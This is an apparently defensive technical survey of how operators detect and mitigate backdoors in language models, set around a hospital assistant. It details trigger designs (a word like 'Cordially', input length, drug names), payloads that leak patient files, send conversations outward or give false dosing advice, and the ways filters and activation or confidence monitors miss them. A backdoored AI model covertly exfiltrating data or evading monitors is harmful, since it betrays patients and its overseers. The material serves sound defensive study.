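Hughes and colleagues did find it easy to tell that something was odd about the models. The backdoored ones were much more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, ranged from 7.5 percentage points below those of clean fine-tunes to 10 points above. They conclude that backdoors made this crudely would probably not get past a normal audit, so such backdoors are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do.

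The methods differ in what an operator must have before starting:

| Method | Task | What the operator needs | Runs the suspect model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Detection and recovery | The model's files and a way to score the payload | Yes |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Detection | The adapter, and about 500 labelled adapters for the same base model | No |
| Lelle, size of the weight changes | Detection | The adapter, and comparison adapters of the same rank for the same base model | No |
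| Lelle, test prefixes | Detection | The adapter, its base model and a definition of a wrong answer | Yes |
| Khilar | Detection and recovery | The weights, the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes | No, only the base model |
| Hughes and colleagues, vocabulary scan | Recovery | The weights and knowledge of the payload | Yes |

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

Better scanners may not close the remaining gaps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are backdoors no practical detector can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program is accurate, but the company can secretly tell customers which trivial details of an application to change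 so that the program approves it.

They give two kinds of construction, which differ in what the auditor can see. In the black-box version, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The backdoor can be added to any model, and it reacts to a digital signature in the input that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The guarantee does not cover an auditor who reads the weights.

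In the white-box version, the auditor receives the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. For every efficient test D,

| P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) | ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is a security parameter that the attacker chooses, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. The left-hand side is the gap between the true and false positive rates, as in the detection bound for documents. That bound applies to every possible detector, while this one applies only to detectors that finish in a reasonable time. A detector with unlimited computing power might do better.

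The white-box proof covers two simple kinds of network, one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer. Neither is a language model. The proof also assumes that problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice are hard, which is unproven, though much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

Later researchers have extended the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) aims at white-box undetectability for a broader range of models, but for networks that have been obfuscated, meaning cryptographically scrambled in a way that preserves what they compute. Khilar's survey mentions two further results, both from 2026. One concerns image-recognition networks, and the other, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, covers a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect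 the backdoor from the weights. In the detection bound, this means the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is close to zero.

These theorems also limit trigger recovery, because an auditor who had recovered a trigger could use it to prove that the backdoor exists. They show that no scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model, but the hospital's backdoor may still be detectable.

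Goldwasser and colleagues discuss protections that do not require detecting the backdoor. For example, a supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, using random numbers from the customer. This suits a customer who needs only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the supplier also contributes expertise, as the hospital's does, because there may be no agreed procedure to check against.

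### Why poisoned training can install only learnable rules

In the constructions above, the attacker designs the weights or controls the randomness of training. Most attacks on language models use poisoned examples instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that these attacks cannot achieve the same secrecy.

Let V be the hidden rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker has a set S of examples labelled according to V and runs a training procedure on it. The result is a model that produces the payload when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, with few exceptions. Now define

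h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload for x, and 0 otherwise.

This h is a program that predicts V, and the attacker obtained it from labelled examples in a practical amount of time. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others, then h disagrees with V on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs. So training a backdoor from examples is learning its rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could repeat the training and learn the rule.

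A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning. A secret key does not change this, because the key is either in the prompt, where the defender can read it, or in the weights, where training on the labels put it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

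The theorem applies only if the rule enters training solely through the labels and the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. It does not cover a supplier who writes the rule directly into the weights, and the hospital cannot tell which method its supplier used. Khilar presents recovering triggers from the weights alone as an experimental instance of Kaneko's claim, but the theorem does not guarantee that a scan of the weights will find anything.

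The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the hospital has none before an incident. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate question and applies the theorem only to reconstructing a rule, not to detecting or removing a backdoor. After a leak, the contractor's queries might be in the hospital's logs. With a trigger like "Cordially", a person reading them would soon notice the repeated word. For a trigger based on writing style or sentence structure, the hospital could train a classifier on the queries if it had enough of them.

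## Filtering the query and adding clean examples to the prompt

The word "Cordially" reaches the hospital's generator in the contractor's question, which a document screen does not check. An operator can defend this route without changing the model's weights. The software can delete suspicious words from the question, paraphrase it, or send altered copies to the generator and compare the answers. It can also keep the question unchanged and add other text to the prompt, such as clean examples.

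### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi and colleagues introduced the best-known word filter, ONION, in 2021. As *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes it, ONION has GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, measure the perplexity of a text with and without each of its words. The score of a word wᵢ in a query q is

sᵢ = PPL(q) − PPL(q without wᵢ).

Suppose a question containing the stray string "cf" has a perplexity of 150, and removing "cf" lowers it to 60. The score of "cf" is then 90. If removing the word "hip" from the original question raises the perplexity to 165, the score of "hip" is −15. ONION deletes the words whose scores exceed a threshold and passes on the rest.

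"Cordially" is a common word but unusual at the end of a short clinical question, so ONION might well delete it. However, GPT-2 may assign an equally low probability to "apixaban", and if ONION deletes the drug's name, the question is useless to the nurse who asked it.

In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefit and the damage of filtering the query. They put backdoors into Llama 2 7B, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative, tweets by emotion, or questions by type. When triggered, the backdoor made the model output a fixed label. They compared ONION with back-translation, in which Google Translate turned each text into Chinese and back into English. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the film reviews.

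| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings such as "cf" | 99% | 41% | 29% |
| A fixed, ordinary sentence | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| Biblical style | 69% | 72% | 31% |
| An uncommon sentence structure | 100% | 96% | 34% |

ONION worked only on the rare strings, and it lowered accuracy on texts without a trigger by six to nine percentage points for film reviews and by 20 to 29 points for question types. The ASR rose in four of the twelve combinations of trigger and task. Mo and colleagues attribute this to ONION deleting harmless words, which left the model with broken sentences. Back-translation never lowered accuracy by more than four points.

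*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) concludes that ONION, and perplexity filters in general, are ineffective against backdoors in language-model agents, which do more than choose a label.

### Where the rewritten question goes

Paraphrasing the query can remove a trigger that nobody has recognised. If a second language model restates the contractor's question as "How many hours before hip surgery must a patient stop taking apixaban?", it will probably drop the closing "Cordially" because the word adds nothing to the meaning.

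This protects the hospital only if the new wording replaces the old one in the prompt. Developers often have a different reason for rewriting queries, which is to improve the search. A nurse who has just asked about apixaban may type "and before a knee replacement?", and the retriever needs a version that names the drug. The generator can still receive her own words, since they are what it has to answer. With ρ(q) for the rewritten query, and the retriever R, screen S and generator G as before, the two designs are

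search only: y = G(q, S(R(ρ(q), D)))

full replacement: y = G(ρ(q), S(R(ρ(q), D))).

| Design | The retriever gets | The generator gets | Likely answer to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | The original, with "Cordially" | The original, with "Cordially" | The three documents in full |
| Rewriting for search only | The paraphrase | The original, with "Cordially" | The retrieved documents in full |
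| Full replacement | The paraphrase | The paraphrase | "48 hours before the operation", if the paraphrase dropped the word |

A product description that mentions query rewriting does not establish whether the generator receives the rewritten query or the original. The paraphrase defence that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested against planted documents rewrites the query before retrieval so that it shares fewer words with the planted passage. That only requires the search to use the rewritten version. The hospital's security team can check by asking a question that contains a harmless invented word and then reading the exact text that the generator received. It should repeat the check on the second and third messages of a conversation, because chat software usually puts earlier messages back into the prompt, perhaps in their original wording.

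The suspect generator should not write the paraphrase, for the same reason that it should not judge the documents. The operator needs a separate, trusted model, with instructions to treat the question only as text to restate. Without those instructions, a user could ask the model to keep a particular word.

Paraphrasing can also change what a question means. A rewriter that turns "under 30 ml/min" into "with reduced kidney function" removes the number the right dose depends on. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, where a paraphrase can corrupt the technical requirements.

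### Using the full question and its essentials together

Yang and colleagues propose a compromise between keeping the original wording and discarding it. A small model first extracts the requirements that determine how the circuit must behave. For example, it reduces "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" to "8-bit synchronous counter". The code-writing model then predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the extract. When the two predictions differ sharply, the method gives more weight to the prediction from the extract.

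They tested this on three models of about seven billion parameters with three triggers: the string "cf" inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct.", and the word "security". The payload was a hidden register that copies the circuit's input without affecting its function, so ordinary tests would pass. The method cut the average ASR from 89% to 2.2% on one set of design tasks and 1.4% on another. ONION, back-translation and paraphrasing all did worse by at least ten percentage points. Code quality improved by up to 8.9 points on average.

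All three triggers were in the part of the request that the extractor discards. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to put them there, because a trigger made of technical requirements might come up too rarely or be discovered in testing. That may be true for chip design, but in the hospital, "apixaban" would be a practical trigger for an attacker who wanted false advice about that one drug, and any useful extractor would keep it.

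The method also takes more work to set up than a paraphraser. Two Verilog engineers labelled the first 100 examples by hand, and the researchers used GPT-4o to expand these to a training set of 9,600. A hospital would need its own version for clinical questions. It would also need access to the generator's token probabilities, and each answer would take roughly twice the computation.

### Changing the question and watching the answer

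A trigger can give itself away by its influence over the answer. One kind of test, STRIP, adds text. It mixes the query with several unrelated, harmless texts, runs the model on each mixture and computes the entropy of the first token of the answer,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of token t. Unrelated additions should make the answers to an ordinary query vary, which gives a high entropy. If the payload appears whatever else is in the text, the entropy is close to zero.

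Other tests look for the opposite sign, a large change in the output when text is removed. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) includes one that deletes words from the query and uses a semantic similarity score to measure how far the response moves from the original. UniGuardian, which *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes, also relies on the output changing markedly when parts of a malicious prompt are removed but staying stable when the prompt is clean.

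For the contractor's question, deleting "Cordially" would shrink the answer from three full documents to one sentence. But deleting "apixaban" or "hip" from an innocent question can also change the correct answer. *Probe before You Talk* notes that the deletion test suits classifiers and may not suit language models with safety training. A plausible reason is that removing one word from a film review usually leaves its label unchanged, whereas removing one word can turn a request the model should refuse into one it should answer.

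In a RAG system, the software should keep the retrieved documents fixed while it varies the question, or a change in the documents could look like the effect of a trigger. The test also takes considerable computation. The contractor's question has twelve words, so the generator must run thirteen times, once for the original question and once to test each word.

### Nine catches and ten thousand false alarms

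A query detector has to find very few triggered questions among a great many ordinary ones. Suppose that the assistant receives a million queries, ten of which contain the trigger, and that a filter detects 90% of triggered queries with a false positive rate of 1%. It catches nine of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. With π for the share of queries that contain the trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

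(0.9 · π) / (0.9 · π + 0.01 · (1 − π)) = 0.0009, for π = 0.00001.

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would need more than 330 hours to review them all. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000, and the studies described here test filters on far too few harmless queries to establish such a rate.

The response to a flagged query therefore matters as much as the detection rate. Blocking every flagged query would refuse 10,000 legitimate questions. Paraphrasing only the flagged queries would be much less disruptive, since a harmless question usually keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

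The hospital can also group the alarms by user. If all ten triggered queries came from the contractor, nine of his ten questions would raise an alarm, which would almost never happen by chance to a user with a 1% false-alarm rate. But false alarms are not spread evenly, and a pharmacist who types rare drug names all day could raise dozens. Listing the words the filter flagged would help tell the two users apart, because "Cordially" would appear in all of the contractor's flagged queries. This pattern would not show up if he sent only one triggered query.

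### Triggers that a rewrite keeps

A good paraphrase preserves a query's meaning, so it also preserves a trigger that depends on that meaning. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues tested an attack called VPI, which uses a topic as its trigger. A rewriter could not remove the topic without changing the user's question. When the payload was a biased tone, the attack succeeded in 82% of triggered cases with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but in only 14% with the 7-billion-parameter version. When a language model was used to judge the prompts, it struggled to recognise those with triggers in the tests where the payload was a refusal.

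Some triggers survive back-translation because they have no meaning to translate. Mo and colleagues tested one that was a string of characters from the hash function MD5, placed in the instruction. Translation software leaves such a string unchanged, and the ASR on film reviews was 88% before back-translation and 89% after. ONION, a filter for odd text, left the rate at 86%.

A trigger does not have to be in the wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. A language model tracks the order of its tokens, so it has information about length, and fine-tuning can make its behaviour depend on that information. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, the average ASR was 91%. In one demonstration, the model revealed the operator's confidential instructions once the input was long enough, even though they had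 not appeared in its training. The rate rose gradually around the chosen length of 64 tokens and reached 100% at 67.

A user can set off such a backdoor without typing anything unusual. In another experiment, the payload was a command to e-mail the conversation to an outsider. The model wrote the command with the correct conversation text in 1% of trials with conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700. The longer group had only 32 trials, and Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

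The backdoor's trigger was the length of the input, so ONION had no suspicious words to find. At its three settings, it shortened the inputs from an average of 100 tokens to 98.4, 95.8 and 89.9, and the ASR fell from 100% to 98.9%, 95.8% and 90.5%. The ASR fell only because some inputs happened to drop below the required length. Further fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, was more effective, reducing the success rate of the backdoor that reveals confidential instructions to about 40%. The retrained model sorted the news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a test of ordinary performance would not have told them apart.

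STRIP adds texts of about 60 tokens to the input, and the backdoor in this test activated at 90 tokens. With original inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was 1.04 for the backdoored model and 0.98 for a clean one, so STRIP did not detect the backdoor. With inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy was 0.01 for the backdoored model and 0.79 for the clean one. But none of those inputs was long enough to activate the backdoor by itself. STRIP had activated it by adding text, which exposed the model but did not identify a malicious query.

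Wen and colleagues do not claim that their backdoor is undetectable. A tester who thinks to check length can ask the same question at many lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The hospital's team could vary the length by adding harmless filler text.

In a RAG system, the trigger would probably be the length of the whole prompt, because Wen and colleagues measure the complete formatted input. Retrieved documents would then help trigger the backdoor, and screening one out might prevent the payload by accident. A nurse could activate the backdoor with a question that happened to retrieve long guidelines. These are inferences, since the experiments did not include retrieval.

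### Putting worked examples beside the question

The filters described so far all try to remove or expose the trigger. Mo and colleagues left it in place and still stopped many attacks by adding correctly answered examples to the prompt. Their results are the best evidence that changing the context can help against backdoors, even if no selection of documents can suppress some of them.

The operator needs a collection of examples of the task with correct answers, and the software places a few of them before each new query. Mo and colleagues tried three ways of choosing them: at random, by similarity to the query, and at random from a set in which ChatGPT had explained each answer. They used five examples per label, so ten for film reviews and thirty for the six types of question. Similar examples often did worse than random ones, and examples with explanations usually did best.

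| Trigger | Film reviews: no defence | Random examples | With explanations | Question types: no defence | Random examples | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 99% | 17% | 10% | 99% | 40% | 12% |
| Ordinary sentence | 99% | 60% | 53% | 100% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69% | 38% | 28% | 52% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 55% | 40% | 100% | 6% | 0.2% |

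The reductions for question types were very large, even for triggers that ONION hardly affected. The method worked less well on film reviews, where back-translation did slightly better against two of the four triggers. With explanations, accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary film reviews but fell by five to nine points on the other two tasks.

The suppression argument does not rule this out, because a screen that only removes and reorders documents cannot add the examples. If E is the set of examples, P(payload | q, Z, E) can be low even when P(payload | q, Z) is high for every document list Z.

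It is less certain why the examples work. Mo and colleagues believe that the examples show the model what the task really is, so that it relies less on the trigger. The backdoor may also weaken simply because the longer prompts are unfamiliar. Mo and colleagues suggest that ordinary accuracy fell for this reason, since the models had seen no examples during fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered when they included examples in the fine-tuning, but they measured only accuracy in that comparison, so we don't know whether the defence still works on a model that is used to seeing examples.

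Their further tests were less favourable. On the newer Llama 3 8B, random examples reduced the ASR on film reviews from 95–100% to 32–69% for the same four kinds of trigger. Asking the model to describe the review before labelling it worked better against three of the four and did not reduce accuracy. The rates were 10%, 65%, 36% and 24%, in the table's order. The researchers also tried drawing examples from 28 other tasks, for operators who do not know what users will ask. This left the ASR between 11% and 76%, and in one case accuracy on clean reviews dropped from 96% to 72%.

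The evidence is weakest for models that write free text, as the hospital's assistant does. Mo and colleagues tested two backdoors that made Llama 2 7B write negatively about a topic. The clean examples they added to the prompt were neutral answers about related topics, such as Donald Trump when the trigger was Joe Biden. The best version reduced the share of negative answers from 49% to 35% for Biden and from 81% to 55% for OpenAI, compared with 1% and 6% for clean models. There appears to be no independent test of the method on a document-copying backdoor.

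The hospital's team could run one on its isolated copy of the generator, using the planted backdoor that copies out invented patient files. Each example would contain a question, some retrieved documents and a short, correct answer that does not copy the documents. If the documents for one example come to 1,200 tokens, five examples add more than 6,000 tokens to every prompt, which makes each query slower and more expensive. The extra length could also activate a backdoor like the one Wen and colleagues built, so the team should test the examples with ordinary questions as well as triggered ones.

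The examples also need protection. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who create a backdoor in a model with sound weights by poisoning the examples in its prompt. Its defence uses measures of confidence and similarity to steer the model towards clean examples. A hospital that writes its own examples can take the simpler approach of keeping them in a separate store that ordinary users cannot edit and having a clinician check every answer.

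## Monitoring the model as it runs and limiting what it can reach

Query filters and clean examples change the prompt. After the model receives the prompt, the hospital can still monitor signals from the model as it writes and check the answer before anybody reads it. The hospital can also decide in advance which files the model may read and where it may send data.

### Linear probes

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Monitoring software can check an activation a with a linear probe, which is a fixed vector w, and raise an alarm if w · a exceeds a threshold. The calculation takes very little compute, but the operator has to run the model on its own machines, because providers don't normally release activations through an API.

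The difficulty is to choose w without examples of triggered queries. In 2024, Anthropic described a simple way to do it for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared. They took the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". In its simplest form, the probe is the difference

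w = a(yes) − a(no).

Although neither text mentions the trigger or the payload, such probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the model would misbehave, and they performed well across several base models and triggers.

Later work shows that generic probes do not work on every backdoored model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) built probes similar to Anthropic's for a model that other researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. One probe came from contrasting requests for cheerful words with requests for curses, and another from contrasting usual with unusual things to say. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from requests without it. The test did not exactly repeat Anthropic's, since the contrasting texts were different,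 and the paper proposes a rival method.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It separated the triggered prompts when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only ten. The hospital, with one contractor among hundreds of staff, would be closer to the second case.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception, using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and answers in simple role-play. Such a probe may not respond to the hospital's backdoor, because the model's activations when it copies out documents need not resemble those when it lies.

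### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed

The main proposal in *Watch the Weights* takes its directions from the weights. For each of two matrices per layer, it splits ΔW, the change from the base model, into components, as the adapter classifiers do, and keeps the output directions of the 20 strongest, on the theory that these directions correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning.

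While the model runs, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each of these directions. The lowest and highest values seen in ordinary traffic set the normal range for each direction. If any token in a new query or its answer falls outside a range, the monitor raises an alarm. The operator does not need to know the trigger or have examples that contain it.

More ordinary traffic means fewer false alarms. Suppose that n − 1 ordinary queries have set the range for one direction, and that another ordinary query arrives. Each of the n queries is equally likely to have the lowest value, and likewise the highest, so the new one extends the range with probability at most 2/n. With t directions,

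P(false alarm) ≤ 2t / n.

The monitor skips the last three layers of Llama 2 7B and checks 40 directions in each of the other 29, or 1,160 in total. After 45,000 queries, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The measured rates were well below that, probably because many directions react to the same queries and the monitor allows a small margin. An assistant that receives 1,000 queries a day would take six or seven weeks to reach 45,000. The bound assumes that new queries resemble the old ones, so false alarms could multiply when another department starts using the assistant.

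Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoors that made Llama 2 7B models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many triggered queries the monitor flagged, first from the query alone and then from the query and answer together.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged from the query | Flagged with the answer | False positives on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
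| LoRA, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, any one of those three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, one invented word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two invented words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

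The paper's summary gives a range of 93 to 100%, but this leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chat and therefore widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the training with three rare words, the monitor flagged 53% from the query but still only 70% with the answer, so common words cannot fully explain the result. How the attacker trains the model also matters. The monitor flagged an average of only 38 to 82% from the query on an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which wrote partly incoherent answers because of poor training data.

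For comparison, the researchers ran BEAT, the detector from *Probe before You Talk*, on the five models trained with poisoned human feedback. BEAT appends the user's text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered queries. One reason it missed so many is that ordinary text such as "Based on the passage above, can you summarize …" also stops the model from refusing, because it changes the task. RAG prompts are full of such instructions, so BEAT could do badly there too.

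Like the scan by Khilar, the monitor needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, with a false positive rate of about 10%, it caught every triggered query in two of the five models. In two others it caught 43% and 45% once the answer was included, and in the last it caught 7%, no better than chance. They give no timings. By a rough count, comparing each activation with 1,160 directions adds less than a thousandth to the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, somebody has to build the monitor into the software that runs the model.

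They acknowledge that the method is "not adversarially robust". An attacker who knows about it could disguise the weight difference, although doing so would make the difference unusually large. More generally, adaptive attackers have evaded activation monitors, though Khilar notes that obscuring a model's activations can make the model less capable.

Auditing and live monitoring need different traffic. The researchers also use the method for auditing, by reading the queries at the extremes of each range, but this can reveal a backdoor only if the traffic includes triggered queries. Live monitoring needs traffic without them, because a trigger already in the traffic counts as normal. If the contractor used "Cordially" during the first six weeks, the monitor would not flag it later. The published version also widens a range after each alarm, so his second attempt might pass even if his first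 did not. The hospital should keep flagged queries out of the ranges until somebody has read them, and should audit the traffic from the first weeks.

### Watching the model's confidence

An operator without access to the activations can monitor the probabilities of the output tokens, which some providers return with the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, use only the probability of the most likely token at each step. Their method relies on the payload occurring far more often in training than any clean response. If a dataset of 10,000 examples is 10% poisoned with one fixed response and the model goes through it three times, it trains on that response 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. It therefore learns to reproduce every token of the payload with near certainty.

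ConfGuard stops the model and raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. In an ordinary answer, the highest probability drops at points where several words could come next. For example, "Stop apixaban" might continue with "48 hours" or "two days".

Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using five kinds of trigger and three sets of questions. When the payload was a malicious command, the average detection rate was between 94% and 99.8%, depending on the model and the questions. The check increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and needed no extra memory.

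False alarms are a bigger problem than the paper's summary suggests. The average false positive rate was 4 to 6% on general chat, the test most like the hospital's assistant. At that rate, the assistant would stop about one in twenty normal answers halfway, which would annoy its users. Because triggered queries are likely to be rare, nearly all the alarms would be false. On multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60% for the worst combination of model, trigger and payload. Detection also weakened on one set of questions when the share of poisoned examples was low, presumably because the model had memorised the payload less firmly.

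All three payloads were fixed strings: a sentence with a web link, a piece of web-page code and the command. The hospital's payload varies with the documents. ConfGuard might still detect it, since a model copying text from its prompt can usually predict the next word with great confidence. If so, it would also stop a harmless answer that quotes a guideline word for word. No published work measures either effect in this setting. A false answer such as "There is no need to stop apixaban" might be too short to set off the alarm, and a backdoor that words its false answers differently each time would give ConfGuard no fixed sequence to detect.

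### Checking the finished answer

An output check examines the model's answer, sometimes together with the question or the retrieved documents. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with a model behind an API. It is most reliable when the operator can describe a bad answer in advance.

A fixed string is the easiest payload to catch. The hospital does not know which string an attacker would choose, but it can forbid whole classes of text that an assistant for clinical guidelines never needs to write, such as system commands, web-page code and links to outside sites. A rule against these three would have caught every payload in the ConfGuard experiments without measuring confidence.

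A disguised leak is harder to detect because the attacker chooses its form. Peng and colleagues' overlap filter stopped word-for-word copying, but the disguised text in *RAGLeak* passed a similar check. Asking a separate model whether the answer fits the question worked much better against disguised text. The hospital could also limit the length of answers. An answer about when to stop a drug doesn't need 1,500 words, and with a limit of 100 words the contractor would have to ask many more questions to copy a long file. One short answer could still reveal a name or a diagnosis.

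A wrong medical answer such as "There is no need to stop apixaban" can have the same form as a right one, so the check has to compare its content with a reliable source, and the clean corpus can serve as one. The retrieved guideline gives 48 hours, so a separate, trusted model that reads both the answer and the guideline could notice the contradiction. This is an inference, not a measured result. The comparison would fail if the documents did not cover the point, and it could easily miss an omitted warning, since an omission does not contradict anything.

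The check also has to run before the answer appears. Many chat programs display each word as soon as the model produces it. If the hospital's program does this, the patient's name could be on the contractor's screen before the check begins. Holding the answer back until it is complete and checked avoids this, but makes the assistant feel slower.

### Giving the generator only what the user may read

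A leak needs confidential material and a way for it to reach an unauthorised person. The operator can restrict both without detecting a trigger.

Many assistants read the corpus through a single account that has access to everything. The contractor cannot open a patient's file, but the assistant can, and it hands him the contents. To prevent this, the search should cover only D_u, the documents that the user u has the right to read:

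y = G(q, S(R(q, D_u))).

If two versions of the hospital's corpus differ only in files the contractor may not read, D_u is the same in both. The retriever then returns the same documents and the generator receives the same input, so its possible answers and their probabilities are also the same. The contractor therefore cannot learn anything about those files from the answers, whatever he types and whatever rule is in the generator's weights.

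This protection removes documents, as a screen does, but it decides by who is asking instead of by what the text contains. It works here because the payload needs those documents. It depends on several conditions:

- The software must take the user's identity from the login and apply the restriction before any text reaches the generator. An instruction in the prompt not to reveal certain files would leave the decision to the suspect model.
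- The generator must not have learned the confidential files during fine-tuning, and no shared memory or stored answer may carry text from one user's session into another's.
- The search index must follow changes in the original permissions. If a doctor loses access to a file, every indexed passage from that file must disappear from her searches too.

A doctor is allowed to read a great many patient files, so access rights do not limit what her own session can expose. If an ordinary phrase she typed matched the trigger, the assistant could copy several files into an answer that she then forwards. The software should therefore give the model only as much text as the task requires. Three 400-token passages expose at most 1,200 tokens, while fifty expose up to 20,000. The hospital could also keep patient files out of general searches, so that a question about apixaban retrieves guidelines and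 a doctor has to name a patient before the assistant opens a file. Retrieving fewer documents can make answers less complete, and defences that rely on voting need many documents, so the operator has to test how far it can reduce the number.

### Tools and outbound requests

Many assistants can also call tools, such as a web search or a memory of earlier conversations. Zhang and Pei built backdoored models that leak user data through such tools (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, April 2026). The supplier offers a model as a specialist for some profession, and its triggers are words that its users will type anyway. One trigger in the medical version was "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug. When the word appears, the model reads what the system has stored about the user, hides this in a web request that looks like a search, and answers the question normally.

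In tests of three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each model made both tool calls in the right order for more than 94% of triggered queries in each of three subject areas. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. With triggers of two or more words, the models made these calls for at most 0.3% of general queries.

The payload needed permission to read the session memory and to send requests to any address on the internet. If the operator removes either permission, the model may still attempt the leak, but the data do not reach the attacker. Zhang and Pei measured the models' calls in an isolated test system with invented user data, so the 94% refers to attempted leaks. How much would leak in practice depends on the permissions in each system.

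The study also tested filters for retrieved text, including NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. When the attacker's server sent back ordinary, relevant information, about 99% of its replies passed the filters. Even a filter that blocked every reply would have been too late to stop the first leak, because the confidential data had already left with the request. Checking the visible answer would also have found little, since the user received a helpful reply.

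Zhang and Pei propose several controls for the point where the model calls a tool, but did not test them:

- Let the search tool contact only approved addresses, and limit how much it can send.
- Inspect outgoing requests for long unreadable strings or for data from memory.
- Separate the permission to read private memory from the permission to use the network, so that doing both in one task requires explicit approval.

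The paper's appendix raises doubts about the first two controls. An assistant that has to search the whole web cannot work from a short list of addresses, and harmless software often sends encoded text, so an alarm for it would produce many false positives. The third control, user approval, is of little use unless the user can see what the request contains and where it is going. In many systems, a user who approves "web search" once thereby approves every later request, and the screen often shows only part of the address.

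The hospital's task is easier because its assistant answers from its own corpus and does not need the internet. The operator can block all outbound traffic from the server that runs the model. It should also stop the chat page from loading images or links from addresses that the model writes, because the user's browser could otherwise send the data out. Blocking unknown addresses would also have stopped the shopping agent that Fogel and colleagues tested from stealing card details, and Zhan and colleagues' coding agents from sending passwords to the attacker.

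Access rights and network limits protect against different attackers. The contractor is a dishonest user who wants files he isn't allowed to read, and restricting his searches stops him even if the server has an open internet connection. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the user is honest and entitled to the data, so access rights let the model read it, and only the limit on outbound requests prevents the theft.

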